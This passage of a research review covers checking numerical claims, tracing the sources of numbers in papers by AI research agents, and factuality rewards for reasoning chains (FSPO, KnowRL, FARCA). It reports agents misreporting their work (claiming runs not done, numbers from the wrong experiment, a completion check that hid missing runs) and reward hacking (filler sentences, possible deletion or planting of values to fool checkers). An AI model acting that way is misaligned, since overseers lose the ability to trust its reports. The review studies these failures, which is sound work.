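| Skepthical | 80.0% / 91.1% | 2.8% / 4.0% |
| Claude Code with detailed instructions | 91.1% / 86.7% | 3.5% / 6.8% |
| GPT-5.5 with the short prompt | 88.9% / 95.6% | 17.1% / 21.4% |

Without running any code, GPT-5.5 found more of the numerical errors than Skepthical did. It also raised false alarms much more often, but those figures cover all types of flags, not just numerical ones. In astrophysics, most of the extra false alarms with the short prompt were about mathematics, so they don't show that its numerical flags were unreliable. The main advantage of Skepthical's fixed checks is that anyone can rerun them and see why a number failed.

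The figures for Skepthical also include errors that its other modules found. In astrophysics, the whole system found 36 of the 45 inserted numerical errors, but the review's section on numbers identified only 27 of the 45 (60%). Some of these 27 may have come from GPT-5.5's final reading. The errors this section missed were in statements the module had never selected for a check.

A report in T2R-bench illustrates how much depends on selection. Qwen2.5-72B wrote it about the stock that two employees handled in January 2020.

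| Pieces received | Report | Source table | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| By Wang Jing | 91 | 101 | 9.9% |
| By Li Kaihua | 369 | 368 | 0.3% |
| In total | 460 | 469 | 1.9% |

All three figures in the report are wrong, but they are consistent, because 91 + 369 = 460. Checking the employees' figures against the total would not reveal an error. The report also correctly lists the seven daily deliveries, which add up to 469, so checking those against the total would reveal one.

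If a text contains the same wrong number everywhere, for example because the authors took it from the wrong run of an experiment, no comparison within the text will expose it.

### How close is close enough?

FacTool rejected a correct division because its code allowed too little rounding. A looser tolerance doesn't solve the problem if it is the same for every number. Here is how a fixed tolerance of 1% would treat four values:

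| Stated value | Recomputed value | Difference | 1% rule | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 369 pieces received | 368 | 0.3% | accepts | wrong |
| 47,269 galaxies in a sample | 47,279 | 0.02% | accepts | wrong |
| a speedup of about 200 times | 195 | 2.6% | rejects | sound estimate |
| a 12% rise in sales | 12.5% | 4% | rejects | correct |

The galaxy count is one of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues inserted. Exact counts and years need to match exactly. If a report names 2024 as the year with the highest sales and the correct answer is 2023, the report is wrong even though the numbers differ by only 0.05%.

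The 200-fold speedup comes from an astrophysics paper in the same study, which describes a calculation that now takes 4 minutes instead of about 13 hours. Dividing 780 minutes by 4 gives 195, which differs from 200 by more than 1% and so fails the 1% rule. But the inputs are rounded, so "about 13 hours" could mean 12.5 to 13.5 hours, and "4 minutes" could mean 3.5 to 4.5 minutes. The speedup could therefore be as low as 750/4.5 = 167 or as high as 810/3.5 = 231, and 200 is well within that range.

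A verifier can still catch errors by calculating such a range. In one of the altered copies, Zubeldia and colleagues changed the 4 minutes to 6. The speedup would then be between 115 and 147, so "about 200" would fail the check.

A verifier that has only the rounded sales figures, 4.0 million for 2024 and 4.5 million for 2025, calculates the 12.5% in the table. Those figures are compatible with any increase from about 10% to 15%. A verifier that uses this range accepts the correct 12%, but it would also accept 14%. To rule out 14%, it needs the unrounded figures.

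When a sentence describes a chart, Lin and Tang allow its percentages to differ from the chart's by up to 2 percentage points. If the chart shows growth of 5%, the text can give any figure from 3% to 7%. The query-based check in the same benchmark has a tolerance of 1%, so it would reject a claim of 6% that the chart check accepts.

### Unstated assumptions and "significantly faster"

Some numbers follow from the data only with an added assumption. An answer about the bicycle figures might include the prediction that "sales will reach 5 million in 2026". A verifier can confirm from past sales that this follows if sales grow by 12% again, since 4,496,000 × 1.12 is about 5.04 million, but can't confirm the prediction without that condition. The condition therefore has to stay in the claim, as it does in medical advice.

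Numbers that match the source perfectly can also hide an assumption. One of the human-checked key points that T2R-bench uses as its standard for the stock report is that Li Kaihua's inventory fell from 41 to 16. Both numbers are in the table, but they refer to different products, so the table doesn't show that any stock fell. A query for Li Kaihua's first and last inventory figures would still return 41 and 16 and appear to confirm the claim.

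T2R-bench's search for digits skips comparisons that contain no number, such as "significantly faster". Lin and Tang's rule for similar wording about charts is that calling a slight increase sharp counts as a partial error. A model has to decide where the boundary between slight and sharp lies.

"Significantly" is harder still because it has a statistical meaning as well as an everyday one. In statistics, a difference is significant if chance variation alone would rarely produce one so large. Suppose two programs are run 20 times each and average 10.0 and 9.8 seconds. If the times typically vary by 0.1 seconds from run to run, the difference is more than six times its standard error, the usual measure of its uncertainty, and is clearly significant. If they vary by a full second, the difference is only 0.6 times its standard error and could easily be chance. A verifier therefore needs the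 individual times, or at least their spread and the number of runs.

In everyday language, "significantly" means "by enough to matter". A saving of 2% may be worth millions to a company with huge data centres and nothing to someone who runs the program once a week. We can't check such a claim by calculation until someone says how large a difference would matter.

Even the average can mislead, since one program may look slower only because a single run took a minute. *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes EDAgent, a system that checks for such problems before it writes a report. For each result, it records the quantity, the variables, the part of the data used, the units and the program output. It then draws a chart to check for extreme values, skewed data or differences between subgroups, and uses GPT-5.1 to decide whether to keep, qualify or reconsider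 the interpretation.

Of 87 reports by EDAgent, 87.4% received the top mark for factual and visual consistency. But GPT-5.1 was the only judge, and it had also interpreted the charts and written the reports.

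## Numbers taken from the wrong experiment: papers written by AI research agents

An AI research agent is a language model that plans experiments, writes and runs the code, and reports the results in a paper. It can produce thousands of result files, so almost any number in the paper will appear in at least one of them. A verifier therefore has to establish the number's *provenance*, meaning the run, table or calculation that produced it. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) tried to do this for papers by nine agents in *Beyond fabrication*. Most of the unsupported numbers they found appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run.

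### The benchmark and its integrity check

The agents' papers came from a benchmark in *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which asked each agent to write follow-ups to 15 papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. For each original paper, a scientist proposed a direction with no known published work and set the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. The agents received the original paper with its code and data, worked without a time limit, and submitted a new paper with their code and logs.

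The agents had instructions that every number in the paper must trace to a log entry. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model and one of the nine agents, then graded each submission four times against a list of specific questions. Of the 135 submissions, 21 passed every question about integrity. Eleven of these were by GPT-6 Astra, six by GPT-5.6 Sol and four by Claude Opus 5.5. No submission met all the scientists' conditions.

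Among the 114 submissions that failed on integrity, Lee and colleagues counted 90 with a mismatch between paper and code, 85 with numbers that contradicted the evidence and 68 with claims of work that the agent had not done. Only two presented hard-coded results as computed ones. Many of the mismatches are small. One paper claims 400 passes through the training data, but the logs show 320. Another claims ten repeat runs, but the agent did nine.

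The number of passes depends on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same questions. It passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Both judges found the fewest faults in the OpenAI agents' papers and the most in those by open-weight models.

### Labels for 256 numbers

A failed integrity check doesn't show which numbers are wrong or why. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore drew 18 papers and labelled 256 numbers from 17 of them, since one had no suitable numbers. For each number, the annotators saw the surrounding text and the three best-matching entries from the agent's result files, and could open other files.

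| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | a result file gives this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| Wrong source | the value occurs only for another experiment, metric, run, dataset or statistic | 47 |
| Not found | no entry in the files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | a setting, such as a tolerance, or an extraction error | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) had the wrong source. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that an automatic checker had accepted. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate the share at 81%.

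The table gives four examples. Fidelity, in the second one, measures how closely two quantum states agree.

| In the paper | In the agent's files |
|---|---|
| an error of 0.045 for the proposed method | a standard deviation of 0.0453 from a different run |
| a fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | the fidelity of the baseline it was compared with |
| an average error over three runs | the error of a single run |
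| an overhead multiplier of 1.57 | a line recording that one step took 1.57 seconds |

The baseline's fidelity looks like a mix-up, because the agent measured the same quantity for two methods. The match for 1.57 could easily be a coincidence. To see how common coincidences are, Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of real numbers to make them certainly wrong, and 88% of the altered numbers still matched something in the files. An invented number would therefore usually have a match too, and an annotator could label it "wrong source". Four in five unsupported numbers occur in the files, but the agents didn't necessarily copy them from there.

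A "not found" number wasn't necessarily made up either. Some of the six numbers came from earlier publications, and others seem to be results the agent calculated while writing and never saved.

The obvious automatic check is whether a number occurs anywhere in the files. This check accepted every traceable number, but also 87% to 95% of the unsupported ones, depending on the sample.

### How the checker identifies a source

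Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a stricter checker that uses no language model. It extracts numbers with a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, and ignores those with only one significant digit. It looks for them only in result files and logs. It doesn't count the agent's notes, code or paper as evidence, because the agent can write a number in them that no experiment produced.

The checker first collects all entries that round to the number in the paper at the precision given there. For percentages, it also accepts the same value as a fraction, so 8.04% matches 0.0804. It then compares the words around the number with the words attached to each entry:

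s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

Here C is the set of meaningful words near the number or, if the number is in a table, in its row label, column header and caption. E is the set of words in the entry's label, line and file path. |C ∩ E| is the number of words the two sets share, and |C ∪ E| is the number of distinct words across them. The checker ignores entries from bulk data, keeps the highest score among the rest, and requires it to be at least 0.12.

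Suppose a paper gives 0.045 as the "mean test error" of a "learned encoder", which makes five words. An entry with exactly those words would score 1, and a line from a timer would score 0. An entry labelled "learned encoder test error std" shares four words out of six, so it would score 4/(√6 × √5), or 0.73. If no entry matched better, it would easily pass the threshold, even though it is a standard deviation and not a mean. The word score therefore excludes unrelated entries well but can miss a confusion between two closely related ones.

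In the last step, the checker compares the number with ten nearby numbers, called decoys. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker puts each decoy in the same sentence, scores it the same way, and certifies the original number only if it scores higher than all ten. This matters when a file lists hundreds of similar results under similar labels, because a wrong number could then match a plausible entry by chance.

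In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 bits matched two entries. The better match was labelled `half_chain_entropy_bits` and scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the checker certified the number. In another paper, a result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11. The checker didn't certify the result, and the annotators independently labelled it "wrong source".

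Alfaqeeh and colleagues set the threshold and the decoy rule before they labelled any numbers, so they could not adjust either to fit the labels. They later found that the program had been using copies of the agent's own paper as evidence and corrected this before drawing the last eight papers.

The checker's two parts, the word score and the decoys, guard against different errors. Of the numbers that matched an entry outside the bulk data, 77% were traceable. The word score raised this to 92%. The decoys didn't raise it further, but they reduced the share of deliberately altered numbers that the checker certified from 18.9% to 1.3%.

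### The checker compared with a language model

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the annotators' written guide, the text around each number and the three best-matching entries. The table covers the 211 labelled numbers that were real claims.

| Method | Traceable numbers accepted, out of 158 | Unsupported numbers accepted, out of 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The number occurs anywhere in the files | 158 | 50 |
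| Checker | 78 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 150 | 19 |

Of the 85 numbers that the checker certified, 78 (92%) were traceable. But by the weighted estimate, it certified only 23% of all numerical claims, so it leaves most of a paper's numbers undecided.

Claude Opus 5.5 found nearly all the traceable numbers but accepted almost three times as many unsupported ones as the checker, all of them from the wrong source. This is partly because it accepted about twice as many numbers overall. On the 129 claims not used for tuning, 89% of the numbers each method accepted were traceable, so an acceptance by the model was about as reliable as one by the checker. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted, 51 were traceable. The model also depended on the checker's search to find the three entries.

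Most of the numbers that the checker did not certify were also traceable (72% in the first sample and 57% in the second). The researchers examined 37 such misses. In 13, the correct entry scored just below the threshold, typically because the sentence contained several numbers and the words about the other numbers reduced the overlap. In 6, the decoys scored as high as the real number, and in 18 a different entry scored highest.

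The checker misses many traceable numbers, which also complicates comparisons between agents. Across 99 papers, it certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers, 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and between 8% and 17% for each of the other agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to real differences in traceability, because the checker found about half of the traceable numbers in a labelled sample, both for GPT-5.6 Sol and for the other agents. However, they had chosen certified numbers for about 40% of that sample, which makes the two shares more similar.

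If the published rates hold for GPT-5.6 Sol, with 63% of its numbers certified and 92% of those traceable, the checker must find at least 58% of that agent's traceable numbers, compared with about a third on average. Part of the gap may therefore come from result files with clearer labels.

An agent could avoid the search by recording the source of each number as it writes. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes linking every claim to its evidence. If a paper reported a gain of 4.2 percentage points, a reviewer could open the linked log and see whether the gain was actually smaller or absent. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend inserting values directly from the result files instead of retyping them. As with the tags in Proof-Carrying Numbers, someone still has to check that the sentence describes the record it points to.

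### Scoring "not verified" as "false"

A claim can lack support because the evidence contradicts it or because the evidence is missing or hard to match. The fact-checking prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) separates these cases by requiring the verdict "insufficient", never "refuted", when the evidence doesn't mention something. Without this rule, the judge marks too many claims as false.

*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) made a similar distinction in an audit of 188 code repositories produced by AI agents. The audit classed 92 as unverifiable, mostly because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. In one of the others, the report gave an image-quality score of 32.24, but the audit system could reproduce only 30.66. The file that should have contained the trained model was a web page, so the system recorded the test as blocked instead of counting the score as wrong.

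A training reward that doesn't make this distinction can penalise correct work. In an invented example, a paper has 20 numbers, of which 18 are correct and 2 come from the wrong experiment. The checker certifies 6 of the correct numbers, about its usual share, and neither of the wrong ones. The table compares a reward that treats uncertified numbers as false with one that leaves them out of the calculation.

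| What the agent does | Reward if uncertified means false | Reward if uncertified numbers are left out |
|---|---|---|
| hands in the paper as it is | 6/20 = 0.30 | 6/6 = 1 |
| corrects both wrong numbers, but the checker can't match the new ones | 6/20 = 0.30 | 6/6 = 1 |
| deletes the 12 correct numbers that are uncertified | 6/8 = 0.75 | 6/6 = 1 |
| deletes all 14 uncertified numbers | 6/6 = 1 | 6/6 = 1 |

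Treating uncertified numbers as false penalises 12 correct numbers along with 2 wrong ones. Correcting the wrong ones doesn't raise the reward unless the checker can match the new values, while deleting correct ones more than doubles it. Leaving uncertified numbers out of the reward removes the incentive to delete them, but then the two errors go unpenalised. A different verifier or a human reader needs to check the 14 uncertified numbers.

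Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors in training. When the errors are random, they shrink the learning signal by the factor

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of correct answers rejected)

The formula is for whole answers, but applying it to the 211 labelled numbers gives a rough comparison. Checking only whether a number occurs in the files gives a J of 0.06, which is almost no signal. The checker gets 1 − 7/53 − 80/158 = 0.36, and Claude Opus 5.5 gets about 0.59. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 would be the better source of rewards even though it accepts more misattributed numbers, because the checker rejects so many correct ones.

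But the checker's errors depend on how the agent words its sentences and labels its files, so they aren't random. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied systematic errors like these by training small models on arithmetic. When the verifier rejected correct answers written in a common equation format, the models learned more slowly at first, then stopped using the format and ended up almost as accurate as models trained with a perfect verifier.

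A research agent might adapt in a similarly harmless way by saving its results under descriptive labels. It could also leave out numbers that are hard to certify, whereas a model that has to solve a sum can't omit the answer.

A verifier that systematically accepts wrong answers can do more damage. In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the verifier accepted every answer containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell almost to zero. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker may have a similar loophole, because the agent writes both the paper and the files used as evidence. An agent in training could learn to save an invented value under a label that matches the sentence in the paper.

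### Traceable results from flawed experiments

An accurate record can still describe a flawed experiment. For one of the benchmark's tasks, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two settings, but its launch program included them at only one. The agent then based its completion check on the launch program's list instead of the original plan, so the check showed 41 of 41 runs complete even though the agent had never scheduled four of the planned runs. A statement that all 41 runs had finished would be traceable, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the agent had carried out the whole plan.

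A number can also be reproducible even when the paper describes a different method from the one that produced it. Shen and colleagues found that 33 of the 96 repositories they could audit reproduced their reported results, but the code in eight of those 33 was inconsistent with the report. Tracing or rerunning a number doesn't reveal this error, so a verifier also has to compare the described method with the code.

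The checker skips whole numbers because most are counts, indices or years, so it would miss the false claims of 400 passes through the data and ten repeat runs. It also needs papers in LaTeX, a typesetting format common in science, and result files that a program can read.

The labels come from two members of the research team and cover papers from only one benchmark, and the second sample contained only 60 real claims. When the main annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the first labels, 5 labels changed, all to "wrong source", so the 92% figure may be slightly too high.

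Some evidence suggests that misreporting is common in other settings. *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) used language models to look for integrity violations in 300 agent runs on 50 research tasks, and found 3,964. Manipulated reporting and inflated claims about the agent's contribution made up 57.6% of them. These categories don't separate misattributed numbers from invented ones, so they can't confirm the four-in-five estimate.

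## Rewarding the sentences of a reasoning chain: FSPO and KnowRL

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, training often rewards only the final answer, so a correct answer earns the full reward even if the reasoning contains false statements. Two methods from 2025, FSPO and KnowRL, add a reward for factual accuracy in the reasoning. FSPO checks whole sentences, while KnowRL checks atomic facts extracted from the reasoning.

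### Why the answer alone is a poor guide

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared ordinary models with models trained to reason at length. In one of their tests, HaluEval-QA, a model must pick the correct answer from a pair in which the other answer is invented. DeepSeek-V3 was right 70.6% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was right 51.8% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Li and Ng read 200 cases that V3 had got right and R1 wrong, and traced most of R1's errors to a faulty intermediate step.

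Some of their other comparisons are weaker evidence about rewards because they involve smaller models that learned by imitating R1's written reasoning rather than through reinforcement learning.

Rewarding only the answer can also leave a model with nothing to learn from. FSPO builds on GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares each output's reward with the average for a group of outputs for the same question. If the whole group is wrong, every output gets 0 and matches the average. A score for the reasoning can still separate better attempts from worse ones.

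### How FSPO scores and steers a sentence

FSPO stands for Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization. Each factual training question comes with Wikipedia passages that serve as evidence. A program splits the reasoning into sentences, and a verifier model, HHEM-2.1, compares each sentence with the passages. A sentence scores 1 if the passages entail it, 0 if they are neutral and −1 if they contradict it. The reward for the whole output is

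R = a + (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N)/N

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, s₁ to s_N are the sentence scores, and N is the number of sentences.

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, give an example of a suitable question: which film has the director who was born earlier, *Wild City* or *Codine*? Henri Colpi, born in 1921, directed *Codine*, and Ringo Lam, born in 1955, directed *Wild City*. The table shows FSPO's reward for four invented outputs.

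| Sentences in the reasoning | Answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| all entailed | *Codine* (right) | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| all neutral | *Codine* (right) | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| all entailed | *Wild City* (wrong) | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| all contradicted | *Codine* (right) | 1 − 1 = 0 |

The output with the wrong answer might correctly state who directed each film and when Lam was born, then name the wrong film. It gets the same reward as a right answer with neutral reasoning. This follows from the formula, and Li and Ng do not report that any model learned to behave this way. With the same reasoning, a right answer still scores one point more than a wrong one.

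GRPO turns the rewards into a training signal called the *advantage*. It subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes everything in the output more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. FSPO reverses the sign of the advantage for an entailed sentence in a below-average output and for a contradicted sentence in an above-average one. Neutral sentences keep the advantage of the whole output.

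Here is an invented group of four outputs with two sentences each. The average reward is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.79.

| Answer | Sentences | Reward | Advantage | Signal for each sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | entailed, entailed | 2 | +1.26 | +1.26, +1.26 |
| right | entailed, neutral | 1.5 | +0.63 | +0.63, +0.63 |
| wrong | entailed, neutral | 0.5 | −0.63 | +0.63, −0.63 |
| wrong | entailed, contradicted | 0 | −1.26 | +1.26, −1.26 |

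Plain GRPO would discourage every sentence in the wrong outputs, including the true ones. FSPO encourages the true ones by reversing the sign of their advantage, but it doesn't change the advantage's size. Oddly, this means an entailed sentence in the worst output gets as much encouragement as one in the best output, and twice as much as one in the second-best.

### Results, and what happened on mathematics

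Li and Ng trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 2,000 factual questions and 8,523 mathematics problems. They applied the sentence score only to the factual questions. For the mathematics problems, about four-fifths of the training set, they used ordinary GRPO and rewarded only the answer. A sentence score would have been of little use there, because no Wikipedia passage entails a step such as "so x = 4".

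The table gives scores before and after training. The hallucination rate is the share of untruthful answers or, for HaluEval-QA, the share of wrong choices. HalluQA is a Chinese test, GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems, and MATH-500 contains competition math problems.

| | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, TruthfulQA | 61.8% → 41.6% | 63.3% → 46.0% | 73.6% → 58.9% |
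| Hallucination rate, HaluEval-QA | 52.0% → 17.0% | 61.6% → 35.3% | 63.3% → 32.9% |
| Hallucination rate, HalluQA | 60.5% → 48.0% | 68.0% → 50.0% | 87.8% → 58.0% |
| Correct, GSM8K | 65.2% → 89.5% | 73.2% → 89.4% | 77.5% → 86.2% |
| Correct, MATH-500 | 35.7% → 75.5% | 51.6% → 74.7% | 33.1% → 68.3% |

These gains include everything the models learned from the mathematics problems. To isolate FSPO's contribution, the researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on the same data once with the answer reward alone and once with the sentence scores added but no signs reversed. Full FSPO did best on both HaluEval-QA and MATH-500, which suggests that the sign reversal matters, not just the extra reward. Any benefit for mathematics must have been indirect, since no step in a mathematical solution got a sentence score.

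Adding factual questions improved accuracy on HaluEval-QA only up to 2,000 questions. Accuracy there was mediocre with 4,000 or 8,000, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell with 8,000.

The model could have raised its sentence scores by padding its reasoning with true statements. Output length gave no sign of this: FSPO's outputs were similar in length to GRPO's, while its reasoning had higher factuality scores. However, a model can add irrelevant facts without lengthening its output by dropping other content.

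### KnowRL and the problem of mixed sentences

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues) uses smaller units than FSPO. It breaks the model's reasoning into atomic facts, as FActScore does with biographies, and checks each fact against a knowledge base. It then combines the verdicts into a single factuality score for the whole chain. The reward also has separate terms for answer correctness and output format.

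KnowRL aims to teach models to recognise the limits of their knowledge, so that they don't fill gaps in their reasoning with made-up facts. Ren and colleagues report that it reduced hallucinations on three hallucination tests and preserved the models' reasoning ability on two reasoning tests.

Each method loses some information that the other keeps. Suppose a chain contains the sentence "Henri Colpi was a French director born in 1955." FSPO's verifier should reject the whole sentence because of the date, so training also discourages the correct words "French director". KnowRL can count the nationality and profession as supported and only the date as wrong, but it then merges these verdicts into one score, so training also encourages the wrong date if the output as a whole is above average.

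*FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep both kinds of information. GPT-4o extracts the atomic facts from each sentence and identifies the words that express each one. The verdict on each fact then changes the training signal only for those words. In the Colpi example, training could discourage the date and encourage the rest.

FARCA also estimates how far to trust each verdict. It deletes the evidence sentence most similar to the fact and runs the verifier again. If the verdict hardly changes, it probably didn't rest on that evidence and gets less weight:

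w = 1/(1 + e^(−(Δ − 0.16)/0.2))

where Δ is the change in the verifier's score, which runs from −1 to 1. If the score falls from 0.8 to −0.6, the weight is almost 1. If it falls only to 0.7, the weight is 0.43.

This test can mislead when two passages state the same fact, because deleting one of them changes little. An invented claim that the passages never mention would also tend to score equally badly before and after the deletion. The verdict on it would then get a weight of only about 0.3, although training should discourage invented claims most.

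Xie and colleagues reran FSPO and KnowRL on two 3-billion-parameter models, using the same mix of factual and mathematical questions as Li and Ng. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Method | TruthfulQA | HalluQA | HaluEval-QA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, answer and format rewards only | 42.6 | 22.7 | 25.1 | 53.2 |
| KnowRL | 42.0 | 20.7 | 25.6 | 51.8 |
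| FSPO | 35.5 | 19.3 | 23.7 | 36.2 |
| FARCA | 45.4 | 25.8 | 26.7 | 63.2 |

FSPO did worse than plain GRPO on all four tests, and KnowRL did worse on three. On the other model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, both beat GRPO on HaluEval-QA but did worse on TruthfulQA, HalluQA and MATH-500. Xie and colleagues suspect that the older methods fail because they give true and false facts the same signal. Yet removing FARCA's word-level targeting lowered its average on the hallucination tests only from 25.4 to 24.4, which is still above KnowRL's and FSPO's averages.

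FSPO's poor result on mathematics is hard to explain this way, because FSPO uses ordinary GRPO for those problems. The result also conflicts with another rerun. When Nie and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on factual questions only, FSPO reached 75.2% on MATH-500, compared with 71.8% for GRPO. Both groups were comparing FSPO with their own method, so neither had much reason to tune it carefully. The large gains that Li and Ng found may depend on the model and the training settings.

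### Suppositions, abandoned attempts and "wait"

A chain of reasoning also contains sentences that the model doesn't put forward as true. This table gives invented examples that could appear in reasoning about the two films.

| Sentence | Likely verdict | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, I should check the birth dates. | neutral | There is nothing to verify. |
| Suppose Colpi was born in 1960. | contradicted | It is a supposition, not an assertion. |
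| Lam directed *Codine*. No, that was Colpi. | contradicted, then entailed | The model corrected its own mistake. |
| *Codine* won a prize at Cannes, so Colpi was born earlier. | entailed | The prize is no reason for the conclusion. |

Li and Ng score connecting phrases and exploratory sentences such as "Wait" as neutral, which counts as 0. This is better than treating them as false, but it still lowers the average. A chain with eight entailed and two neutral sentences averages 0.8, and deleting the neutral ones would raise the average to 1. The formula therefore gives the model a mild incentive to stop writing such sentences, even those that help it find a mistake.

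FARCA removes this incentive by leaving out sentences with nothing to verify before it extracts any facts. In Nie and colleagues' training, a sentence gets 1 if HHEM-2.1 classifies it as faithful to the text and −1 otherwise, so whether a sentence such as "Wait, I need to think" is penalised depends on how HHEM-2.1 scores it. They label such sentences "neutral" only when measuring hallucinations with another model, Qwen3-32B.

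Suppositions are harder to filter out because they look like facts. If the verifier ignores the word "suppose", FSPO will discourage the supposition even when the output's answer is correct. This would be especially harmful in mathematics, where a proof by contradiction starts from a statement that turns out to be false. Li and Ng avoided the problem by not scoring mathematical steps.

When the model abandons an attempt, the verdict on the false sentence is correct, but the training signal may still be unhelpful. The model's statement about Lam was false and would mislead a reader who stopped there, but the model then corrected it. FSPO discourages the false sentence and encourages the correction, although the correction makes sense only after the mistake. To treat suppositions and corrections properly, a verifier would need information about each sentence's role, for example from labels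 like ReasonDiag's, and about which later sentences withdraw it.

The sentence about Cannes has the opposite problem. *Codine* did win Best Screenplay there in 1963, and Colpi was born earlier than Lam, but the prize doesn't show who was born first. A verifier that looks for evidence of each part can still accept the sentence. Coherent factuality would require each step to follow, whereas FSPO and KnowRL check only whether the evidence supports what the model wrote.

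### Rewarding true sentences can produce filler

Nie and colleagues observed a model exploiting rewards for true sentences. During training, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered the question about *Wild City* and *Codine* with a long series of statements about who had directed which film. It repeated them in slightly different words, often adding that this "aligns with" the information provided. It mentioned the dates 1921 and 1955 but never compared them, and it ended its reasoning by naming the directors instead of the film. Most of these sentences were *filler claims*, which are supported but don't help answer the question.

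Their February 2026 method, designed for small reasoning models, changes the reward in three ways:

- If the answer is wrong, every part of the reasoning gets −1. Sentence scores count only when the answer is right.
- A true sentence earns less if it closely resembles an earlier one. The reduction is 0.2 for the first repetition, 0.4 for the second, and so on, so the fifth earns nothing. A separate penalty applies to repeated phrases.
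- When the verifier finds an unfaithful sentence, the program cuts the output just before it, and the model writes a new continuation. Training can then compare two outputs with the same faithful beginning.

The rule about wrong answers removes the tie in FSPO's formula, because a wrong answer no longer earns anything for true sentences. But it also discourages correct steps in failed attempts, which FSPO was designed to protect. The penalty for repetition would not catch all filler. For example, the output about the two films also described Lam's studies in Canada and his work with Jean-Claude Van Damme, which were irrelevant but not repeated.

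The researchers tested the method on questions that come with a text containing the answer. Each cell in the table gives the share of answers faithful to the text, then a score for how well the answers matched the reference answers. Both are averages over five datasets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | FSPO | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2 / 44.9 | 77.3 / 38.7 | 69.5 / 54.2 | 79.8 / 62.3 |
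| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3 / 60.2 | 80.0 / 63.7 | 81.7 / 61.5 | 83.5 / 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 / 69.3 | 81.8 / 69.9 | 90.2 / 69.5 | 91.5 / 73.7 |

The new continuations contributed more to faithfulness than the penalty for repeated content. Removing them lowered the DeepSeek model's faithfulness from 79.8% to 67.2%, almost back to where it started and well below plain GRPO, while removing the penalty lowered it only to 77.9%. Scoring sentences alone made the answers more accurate than GRPO did, but it was not enough to make them more faithful.

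The reasoning improved as well. On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, Qwen3-32B judged 21.0% of the DeepSeek model's sentences unfaithful before training, even when the final answer was right, and 7.5% afterwards. Plain GRPO made the same model's answers more faithful but its reasoning less so, which supports Li and Ng's worry about rewarding only the answer.

The verifier is imperfect. Nie and colleagues had students label the sentences in 200 of the DeepSeek model's outputs, and against those labels HHEM-2.1 had a precision of 86% and a recall of 83%. Training will therefore penalize some correct sentences and reward some false ones.

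### Checking whether a step uses the right evidence

Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, also object that rewards for factual accuracy allow steps that are true but irrelevant. They check whether a step relies only on the evidence needed to answer the question. For the two films, that evidence is who directed each one and when the directors were born. A sentence about Lam's studies in Canada would fail this check even though it is true and new.

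They also avoid reversing the training signal. In an above-average output, steps that pass the check get full encouragement and the others get less. In a below-average output, steps that fail get the full penalty and the others get a smaller one, so a true step in a wrong answer is still discouraged, but only mildly.

A "wait" sentence passes automatically under this definition because it relies on no evidence. A bad inference from the right facts also passes. For example, "Lam was born in 1955 and Colpi in 1921, so Lam is older" uses only the needed evidence, but its conclusion is false. Gui and colleagues assume that a model that uses all the needed evidence will reach the right answer, and they found that their assumptions held in more than 80% of cases. The output that gave both birth dates without comparing them is an exception.

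## Rewarding supported claims in long answers: FactGRPO and its reproduction

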